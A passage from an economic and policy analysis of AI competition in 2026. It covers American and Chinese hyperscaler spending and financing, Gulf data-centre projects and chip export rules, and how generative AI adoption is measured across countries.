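The Chinese companies' shortfall is now larger than the American one in dollars, even though they spend far less. It equals about 35% of their capital expenditure over the nine months, compared with 2.5% for the American companies. Much of the Chinese shortfall is due to the timing of payments. Tencent paid 86 billion yuan in advance for computing capacity in the third quarter, and without those payments its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Paying early reduces what Tencent has to pay in later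 quarters, but it expects its capital expenditure to stay near the current peak through 2027.

### Bonds in America, loans and shares in China

American companies have mostly covered the shortfall by borrowing. Rhodium found that the five companies in the table raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Amazon raised another $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. The five companies also spent $68 billion less on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, a cut of 83%.

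Chinese AI companies rely more on bank loans and sales of new shares, such as Alibaba's in August. Rhodium says they have not yet turned to the bond market.

A company has to repay its bonds however much its AI investments earn, but it keeps the money from long-term bonds until they mature, even if markets fall. It doesn't have to repay shareholders, but if its share price falls, it has to issue more shares to raise the same sum. Alibaba's shares have lost about 40% this year, so it would now have to issue about two-thirds more than in January.

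Rhodium therefore expects further expansion in China to depend on the stock market. State money could help, but Rhodium thinks it will go mainly to chips rather than to the leading AI laboratories. The Chinese internet companies also earn much of their cash from online shopping and advertising, which bring in less when household spending slows.

Alibaba plans its heaviest investment for 2027 and the first half of 2028, and expects positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the same five American companies plus SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029.

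### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England said that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers). That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

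Much of the exposure consists of guarantees and future leases, such as Meta's in Louisiana and Texas, which don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

The financing is circular when suppliers support their own customers. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* cites Nvidia, which backs the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. If one of those companies ran short of revenue, its lenders could call on Nvidia's guarantee just as Nvidia was losing a buyer.

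The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI companies' borrowing over the year. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that these companies were making it harder for other businesses and governments to borrow. By November, the Bank thought their borrowing could push up real interest rates worldwide, and noted that some private lenders had become choosier about data-centre deals. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index, had just lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. They later recovered part of it, and the damage to other markets was limited.

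### A durable lead or overbuilding

People who see American spending as a durable lead can point to customer demand. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 103% at Google and 48% at Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft also has $677 billion of contracted business that it has yet to deliver. Data centres need most of their money at the start and earn it back over years, so a period of negative cash flow is normal. The sites would remain even if investors lost money, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that buildings, power equipment and cooling have a useful life of 15 years. Sites that already have a grid connection are especially hard to replace.

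In the same model, however, the chips last only about four years, so a company has to keep buying them to maintain its computing capacity. Some of the contracted demand also comes from customers that themselves depend on investors. OpenAI can honor its $300 billion contract with Oracle only if it keeps growing or raising money. Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever, although weak advertising revenue contributed. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to run a cash deficit of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

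A market fall would probably slow investment by the largest American companies but not stop it. In the first nine months of 2026, cash from the five companies' operations covered 97% of their capital expenditure, or 91% after dividends. Without borrowing, selling shares or using savings, they would have had to cut capital expenditure by about a tenth while still paying dividends. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies a cut of about 14% before dividends. Amazon would be in a much harder position, since cash from its operations covered only 56% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter.

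These calculations assume that operating cash flow holds up, which is doubtful in a crash. AI start-ups that pay their cloud bills with investors' money would run short at the same time. Developers and laboratories that rely on outside finance would have to stop building much sooner than Microsoft or Google.

By Rhodium's figures, annual American investment could halve and still be nearly three times China's. A worldwide fall in share prices would also hurt Chinese companies that need to sell new shares, although Beijing could direct state-dominated banks to keep lending. A slump of several years would be more dangerous for the American lead, because American companies might stop replacing their ageing chips just as Chinese factories became able to make many more chips.

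## The Gulf states as investors, hosts and customers

American AI companies are short of cash and of sites with enough electricity. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offer both, and also buy the companies' products. Neither country makes advanced AI chips. That makes them part of the American lead rather than rivals to it, though the US government has less control over AI computers in Abu Dhabi than in Texas.

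The Gulf still has far less data-centre capacity than the United States. The six Gulf monarchies had 1,055.5 megawatts (MW) of data centres of all kinds in operation in 2026, according to *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan about an industry report. That is about 2% of the 52 gigawatts (GW) that the International Energy Agency counted in the United States at the end of 2025.

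### Money for American laboratories

In 2026, Abu Dhabi's MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. The four rounds raised $237 billion from all investors combined. MGX plans to invest about $10 billion a year, so its entire annual budget would have covered only about 4% of that total.

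MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm, raised $49 billion for a new fund, $4 billion above its target. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that the money came from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf, so counting the whole fund as Emirati would overstate Abu Dhabi's contribution. MGX also joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion, and is a partner in a planned AI campus near Paris.

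MGX is one of the companies behind the US Stargate venture. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) links that figure to the two countries' AI partnership, but the pledge also covers energy and manufacturing. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, 14 times what MGX plans to invest.

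Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain now wants to rely less on the Public Investment Fund and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a fund that would pay for data centres in the kingdom.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, makes it harder to predict how much Gulf money will be available. Oil cost about $110 a barrel in early November, about 50% more than just before the war, but the fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, said that shipping and logistics had risen from 5% to 30% of the cost of a barrel, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*.

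### What is planned and what is running

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi, originally on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) warns that people often confuse the two, and that everything after the first phase is still only planned.

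Reports differ on what the roughly $30 billion cost covers. Reuters gives $30 billion for the 1 GW Stargate UAE project, while The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* gives "more than $30 billion" for the whole 5 GW campus. Reuters' version is more plausible because it works out to $30 million per megawatt, fairly close to the $38 million in Epoch AI's cost estimates. For 5 GW, $30 billion would be only $6 million per megawatt.

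| Project | Announced | Chip licences | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW, including Stargate UAE | Approved companies need none | Stargate UAE only | None reported by November 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Approved companies need none | First 200 MW, almost finished in October | None reported by November 2026 |
| Humain | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent | 100 MW at Oxagon | Nvidia and AMD systems, total size unpublished |

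Stargate UAE's first buildings went up quickly. Khazna Data Centers, the Emirati company in charge of them, said in Khaleej Times's *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that it had enclosed two 100 MW halls within about a year of the project's announcement. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 MW as almost finished, and the report Al Bayan obtained forecast that they would start running before the end of the year.

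The plan is then to add 250 MW every quarter, which would complete the remaining 800 MW in about a year. But according to the same report, only 416.5 MW is under construction in the whole UAE, apparently including the first 200 MW. So most of the capacity Stargate UAE is supposed to add in 2027 doesn't seem to be under construction yet.

Humain's 2027 target of 1.7 GW is even further from what exists. Saudi Arabia has 485.9 MW under construction and at most about 580 MW in operation, which is the total for the five Gulf states other than the UAE. Even if Humain owned every data centre operating or under construction in the kingdom, it would have less than 1.1 GW.

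Humain's firmer plans are much smaller. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 MW of computing capacity, with about 27,000 chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 14 MW are due to start arriving in late 2026 and 70 MW from mid-2027. An unnamed American client would get 50 of those 70 MW, but the companies have yet to sign final agreements for them. Humain's cloud service already runs on Nvidia and AMD chips, and the American software company Adobe has agreed to move some of its AI work to it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

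Both countries advertise cheap and plentiful energy, but the UAE would still have to build power stations for a campus this large. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres took about 3. At full load for a whole year, the projects would use:

- Stargate UAE: 1 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 terawatt-hours, almost three times what all the country's data centres use now
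- The full campus: 5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of national consumption

State-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. If all of that power went to the campus, it would meet two-fifths of the campus's planned demand. The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, while American developers wait in a queue for power.

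### A ranking that put the UAE second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million. China is seventh, with 400,000. TRG's figures for the top ten countries add up to about 79 million, but Stanford HAI later counted 17.1 million in the whole world.

TRG's figures for the UAE are plausible only if they include planned sites. TRG lists 6.4 GW of power capacity there, more than 13 times the 475.8 MW that all Emirati data centres had in operation in 2026. The 5 GW campus and the 1 GW Stargate UAE would account for almost all of the 6.4 GW. If TRG included both, it counted Stargate UAE twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the campus.

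The number of chips is another sign. TRG credits the UAE with about 188,000, so each would have to equal:

23,100,000 ÷ 188,000 ≈ 123 H100s

Nvidia's B300 equals about 2.5. Dividing France's computing total by its chip count gives a believable 2.4. The most likely explanation is that the Emirati computing total includes planned sites whose chips are missing from the chip count.

TRG took its data from Epoch AI's list of AI clusters. In Epoch AI's own analysis of that list, China had more computing power than the rest of the world combined, excluding the United States, so the UAE can't have been second. Counting planned sites also favours countries that publicise their plans, which probably helps to explain why China ranked so low.

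If the UAE's 475.8 MW powered only AI chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the total would be at most roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4% of TRG's figure. The true number must be lower, because Emirati data centres also run ordinary cloud services.

### Who may receive the chips

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each allowance equals about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's whole site at Horinger. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, estimates that a gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill only about 70 MW, which is small for projects of this size. The UAE's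 ambassador to Washington announced in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived.

The rules for the two countries then diverged. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes NATO members. The UAE is the only one in the group that doesn't belong to the international export control agreements (Freifeld, 2026).

Joining the group does not in itself free AI chips from licensing. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that BIS still requires a licence unless the user is on an approved list:

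- **Emirati government agencies** qualify, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations don't, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), unless BIS lists them separately.
- **American companies** such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI qualify for their sites in the UAE.
- **G42 and Core42**, a related company, qualify for now, but they have to become American companies by April 2027. Skadden gives the deadline as 10 April and Latham & Watkins as 6 April.

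MGX still needs licences, though BIS has promised to review its applications favourably. Other Emirati companies can ask to join the list. BIS then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*.

Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group, so Humain still needs licences. Humain's 27,000 Nvidia chips are fewer than the 35,000 it may buy, but most of them would be from the newer Rubin generation. The limit is based on equivalent capacity, so each of these faster chips would use up more of it.

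G42 plans to meet its deadline by selling most of its shares to American investors, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times republished as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. All of G42's chips would then be counted as American rather than Emirati in a tally by owner, although they would stay where they are and Abu Dhabi would still supply their power.

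Less is public about how the two governments supervise the chips. Khaleej Times describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint American and Emirati oversight. In January Soliman, who supports the exports, urged the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements.

Cutting AI ties with China has not kept Chinese cloud companies out of the UAE. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the UAE and the United States announced their AI partnership. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), on a Russian technology site, reports that G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers and that Huawei tried to sell AI chips to the UAE. The Emirati ambassador now says his country is "all in on American tech". Alibaba's Dubai site doesn't show that G42 broke its promise.

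### OpenAI's customers in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, including to forecast oil supply, demand and prices. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. The Abu Dhabi government will convert some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help officials check permit applications. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, agreed to expand the use of OpenAI's technology in Emirati government, business and education over five years.

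Abu Dhabi's government describes its project as a step towards the world's first "AI-native government". The project currently consists of one pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Officials still make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the regulation behind it.

The models for ADNOC and the government run on chips inside the UAE. An OpenAI manager told WAM, the state news agency, that talks between the company and Emirati officials began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). The country has since become a source of computing capacity for OpenAI as well as a market.

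These deals are hard to treat as ordinary sales because the same people are on several sides of them. Mubadala and G42 are partners in MGX, which owns part of OpenAI. The Business Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that in October OpenAI was also asking MGX and other Emirati funds to help anchor a $30 billion funding round. ADNOC may well find the models worth paying for, but a purchase by an investor's close associates is weaker evidence of demand than one by a company with no stake in OpenAI.

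### The war with Iran

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and also came under attack.

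The war got the UAE better access to American chips. According to The Wall Street Journal, the UAE lobbied Washington against starting the war. After Iranian drones hit the country, it carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked the White House again for better trade status. BIS granted it in July, citing the country's role in the war.

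The war also made the sites more expensive and possibly less useful. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW plan, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Each new site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Splitting the chips between sites can slow large training runs, but it is less of a problem for inference, because requests from different users can run separately.

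G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Khazna says none of its data centres failed during the attacks. Khazna had bought much of the equipment for Stargate UAE early and stored it on site, so the fighting didn't delay construction. But according to Al Bayan, the region added little new capacity in 2026, partly because of the conflict. Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference until 2027 after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people.

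### Do Gulf sites add to American capacity?

Soliman argues that the United States can stay ahead of China only by adding computing power abroad as well as at home. Sites in the Gulf would give American companies a base for selling to Asia and Africa, and would keep both host countries using American chips and following American security rules. OpenAI says in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the cluster could serve an area with up to half the world's population.

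The argument depends on whether American companies are short of chips or of places to put them. Sending a chip to Abu Dhabi adds a great deal to the computing power they can use if the chip would otherwise wait a year for a grid connection, but nothing if it would otherwise run in Texas. Many American projects now face such waits, and local opposition is growing. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which the share of Americans opposed to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. So at least some Gulf capacity would add to the computing power American companies would otherwise have.

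The amount is modest for now. At Soliman's rate, all of Stargate UAE would hold about 500,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 has today and about 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The Gulf could matter much more in the 2030s if the campus and Humain both reach their targets, but neither has much of that capacity under construction.

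Critics worry most about technology reaching China. The earlier licences for G42 were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the UAE has shown it can keep a data centre secure. Running OpenAI's models in the UAE probably also means storing their parameters there, and a thief could copy them without moving any hardware. The November rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in the Gulf, but does little to prevent theft.

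The hosts are also autocratic monarchies. This helps them build fast, since residents can't vote a project down. In the United States, voters backed limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). But autocracy also leaves many decisions to a few people. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs MGX, also controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump has reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. A BIS official told a House committee that he had not discussed the chips with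 the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

If the American and Emirati governments fell out, the United States could stop deliveries and support, but it couldn't easily get back the chips already in Abu Dhabi. Those chips would lose value every year, and the UAE couldn't replace them with anything as good, since Chinese factories can't yet meet demand in China. The UAE therefore has a strong reason to keep to the agreement as long as American chips stay well ahead.

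Attack is the hardest of these risks to reduce. American companies can limit their losses by using the Gulf mainly to serve nearby customers and keeping their most important training runs in the United States. The planned network of smaller sites would suit that division of work.

### Pax Silica and the threatened tax

In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. In November the UAE and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that closer American scrutiny could help the UAE if it made its data centres exceptionally safe.

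On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, including the projects these agreements were meant to support. He said that China would otherwise "take all of them". AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details of how he would enforce this and said he had not yet told his officials. Only four months earlier, his administration had dropped the licence requirement for chips that American companies send to their own sites in the UAE.

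The threat may come to nothing. The power to tax belongs to Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Trump didn't say which of his own powers he might use instead. The uncertainty could still delay decisions on sites that take years to pay for themselves. Some people in the Gulf see an opening for local companies, but those companies would still depend on American chips and export policy.

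To keep buying chips without a licence, G42 has to become an American company by April 2027. That could expose it to the tax Trump says he wants to impose on American companies that build data centres abroad.

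## Who is using AI, and for what

The United States leads in AI investment and compute but ranks 21st in the share of working-age people who use generative AI, while the UAE ranks first. China installs far more industrial robots than either, and in July 2026 Chinese models held the top six places in a ranking of use by software developers. American laboratories still earn roughly ten times as much from their models as Chinese companies do. If adoption decides national power, which country is ahead depends on how adoption is measured.

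### The share of people using AI

Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the world for generative AI use in the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of people using it, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the UAE. The UAE figure is a mistake in the text, as Stanford HAI's chart and the source of the data, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), both give 64.0%. Stanford HAI also describes the rates as survey-based, but Microsoft calculates them from records of computer use.

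Microsoft has since published two newer editions. The latest covers the second quarter of 2026 and came out in September.

| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
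| China | 15.4% | – | 16.4% | 17.5% |

Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) has the newest figures for the UAE and Singapore. TVN24's *Co trzeci Polak korzysta z AI. Polska zrównała się z Niemcami* (2026) has those for the United States and China, and puts China 67th of 147 countries. Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th in one quarter. Some coverage of Microsoft's Q2 2026 report, such as ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), still gives the previous quarter's figure of 70.1% for the UAE.

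People in richer countries generally use AI more, but the American rate is lower than the country's income would predict. Stanford HAI links this gap to Americans' caution about the technology. Microsoft attributes the high rates in the UAE and Singapore partly to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use. According to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, Microsoft concludes that leading in AI development doesn't by itself bring wide use.

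### From computer records to a national rate

Microsoft doesn't ask people whether they use AI. Its researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain that they start with data that Windows computers send to the company. The data show whether a user visited one of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The basic calculation is:

share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

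Many users refuse to send these data. Where the share who agree is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own rate with the global one. If people in a country agree half as often as the world average, for example, the two rates get equal weight. This blending makes countries with unusually high or low rates look more typical.

The second term is the number of computers per working-age person, converted to a scale on which the lowest country gets 0.1 and countries in the top tenth get 1. It is only loosely a share of people, because a country in the top tenth counts as if everyone of working age had a computer.

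The adjustment for phones relies on two assumptions that are hard to check. One is that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use. The other is that using AI on a computer makes someone no more or less likely to use it on a phone. Suppose 40% of a country's people use AI on a computer and 50% on a phone. On the second assumption, 20% use both, and the national rate is:

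40% + 50% − (40% × 50%) = 70%

If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true rate would be 50%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably overlap more than their estimate assumes, but they expect this to inflate the estimate only slightly.

The rates also miss some AI use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that they exclude AI features built into other software, such as office programs. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that they only partly cover Apple devices, which are especially common in the United States.

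In a survey tracked by Harvard's Project on Workforce and cited by Stanford HAI, 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI in 2025, almost twice Microsoft's US figure for the second half of that year. Survey respondents forget or exaggerate, but the difference is too large to treat either number as a precise national rate.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the UAE, which tops its ranking. The company has announced $15 billion of investment there, including $1.5 billion in G42, according to the Greek news site news.gr. There is no sign that this affected the calculation. The UAE's lead of 40 percentage points over the United States is too big for ordinary measurement error to explain, although the UAE's exact rate is much less certain.

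### Why the Chinese rate is too low

China's official estimate of AI users is about four times what Microsoft's figures imply. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, estimates that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). *Measuring AI Diffusion* equates 20% of China's working-age population with about 195 million users, so Microsoft's latest rate of 17.5% implies about 171 million.

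CNNIC's percentages use a different base, the whole population of China, including small children and the very old. Huanqiu reports that CNNIC counted 602 million users in December 2025, a rate of 42.8%, which implies a population of 1.41 billion. The rate of just over 50% for June 2026 is also a share of the whole population. TechNode (2025) describes CNNIC's 36.5% rate for June 2025 as a share of internet users, but the 515 million users behind it also imply a total of 1.41 billion.

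App data support the higher count. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese research firm QuestMobile found 499 million people using AI apps in May 2026, up 85.4% in a year. That figure excludes AI built into phones and other apps. The most popular app, ByteDance's Doubao, had 382 million monthly users, more than twice the number of AI users that Microsoft's data imply for all of China.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* omits Doubao from its list of 19 services, and Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are incomplete. The trend in Microsoft's figures is another reason for doubt. Its researchers' estimate of Chinese use fell from 20% in mid-2025, after the release of DeepSeek's R1, to 17.5% in the newest edition, during a year in which both CNNIC and QuestMobile recorded rapid growth.

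The true Chinese rate is probably at or above the American one on Microsoft's definition. Even if a fifth of QuestMobile's users were under 15 or over 64, a generous allowance, the remaining 399 million would be about 41% of working-age people, compared with 33.0% in the United States. But this compares app data with an estimate from Microsoft's conservative method. Surveys allow a fairer comparison and put both countries slightly above 50%, though the American survey excludes children and older people and covers an earlier year. The evidence doesn't support a confident ranking of the two countries.

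### Rates and numbers of people

A small country can have the highest rate and still have few users. The UAE has roughly 9 million people of working age and the United States roughly 220 million. Using Microsoft's rates for the second quarter of 2026:

- UAE: 73.3% × 9 million ≈ 6.6 million users
- United States: 33.0% × 220 million ≈ 73 million users
- China: 17.5% × 975 million ≈ 171 million users

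The United States has about 11 times as many AI users as the UAE, although the share of its working-age people who use AI is less than half the UAE's. Even if every working-age person in the UAE used AI, the country would have an eighth as many users as the United States. The American share rose by 4.7 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, adding about 10 million users, more than the UAE's entire working-age population.

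China has the most AI users by any of these figures, including the one that is almost certainly too low. Its lead is larger in survey data. If 53% of the roughly 205 million Americans aged 18 to 64 use AI, that is about 110 million people, less than a sixth of CNNIC's total for China. Most of that difference is due to China's larger population.

The share of people who use AI is a better guide than the number of users to how far AI has changed ordinary life and work in a country, and so to whether its government and schools have done something others could copy. The number of users is a better guide to the size of the market and how much feedback developers can collect. The Gulf states can be a model for other countries, but their populations are too small to make them a large market.

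### How much people and firms use AI

All these totals count a person who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026) makes this criticism of Microsoft's measure.

People in China typically use AI often but briefly. In QuestMobile's data, users opened AI apps an average of 92.7 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or about three two-minute sessions a day. Most people use AI for simple tasks. CNNIC found that 76% of users asked it questions, 48% processed images or videos, and 36% used it for work summaries, minutes or presentations, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Use of AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year.

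Anthropic publishes more detailed data on the use of its Claude models. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 3% of the use would score 3. Unlike Microsoft's rate, the index rises when existing users use Claude more. But it covers only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so a low score can mean that people prefer a competitor or can't get access.

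In Anthropic's data on Claude, computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of use throughout 2025, and the share for education and library work rose from 9% to about 14%. Users handed over a whole task in 41% of conversations in January 2025. That share reached 49% in August and then fell, so use did not shift steadily from assistance to automation that year. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the 40% share for computer and mathematical tasks is probably too high for AI use as a whole.

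Surveys of business use are even harder to compare. In a 2025 McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 88% of organisations used AI and 70% used generative AI, though use in a single department was enough to count. The largest increases were in Europe and China, but the survey's Chinese region includes Taiwan and Hong Kong. In almost every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations had widely deployed agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The technology has improved so much since then that this figure is surely out of date.

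CNNIC says that more than 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026. "Larger" is an official category that starts at annual revenue of 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so it includes many modest firms. This figure is hard to compare with McKinsey's 88% because it covers only factories in one country, while McKinsey's mostly covers companies that a global consultancy can reach. Neither figure helps much in ranking China against the United States, and the surveys that CSIS compared contradict each other.

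Job advertisements give a rough measure of how deeply firms use AI. In 2025, 2.9% of postings in the UAE listed AI skills, compared with 2.6% in the United States and 4.7% in Singapore, according to data in Stanford HAI's report from Lightcast, a labour-market research firm. The UAE's rate of personal AI use is more than twice the American rate, but its demand for AI skills is only slightly higher. This suggests that its lead is mainly in how many people use AI, and much less in how far companies have built it into their work. Stanford HAI's charts do not include mainland China.

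More AI use does not necessarily mean larger economic gains. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but the gains were smaller in tasks that needed deeper reasoning. It describes the evidence on economy-wide effects as early and mixed. A country where most users ask AI a few questions a day may gain much less than one with fewer users who do most of their programming with it.

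### Revenue

Revenue is a useful measure of AI use because it reflects what customers will pay for. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI companies are far behind American ones in revenue and profitability. It estimates the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese models at about $10.7 billion, a tenth of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic. Annual recurring revenue is a company's current monthly income from subscriptions and regular use, multiplied by 12.

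The gap in revenue is larger than the gap in use. Spread over China's 700 million users, $10.7 billion in revenue is about $15 per person a year, and some of it comes from businesses and foreign customers. Most Chinese users pay nothing. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can earn money from AI through advertising or shopping, income that may never be counted as model revenue.

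Prices have the same effect on sales to businesses. Revenue is the amount of work a model does multiplied by the price of that work. If Chinese companies charged a fifth of the American price, a tenth of the revenue would mean half as much paid work:

0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5

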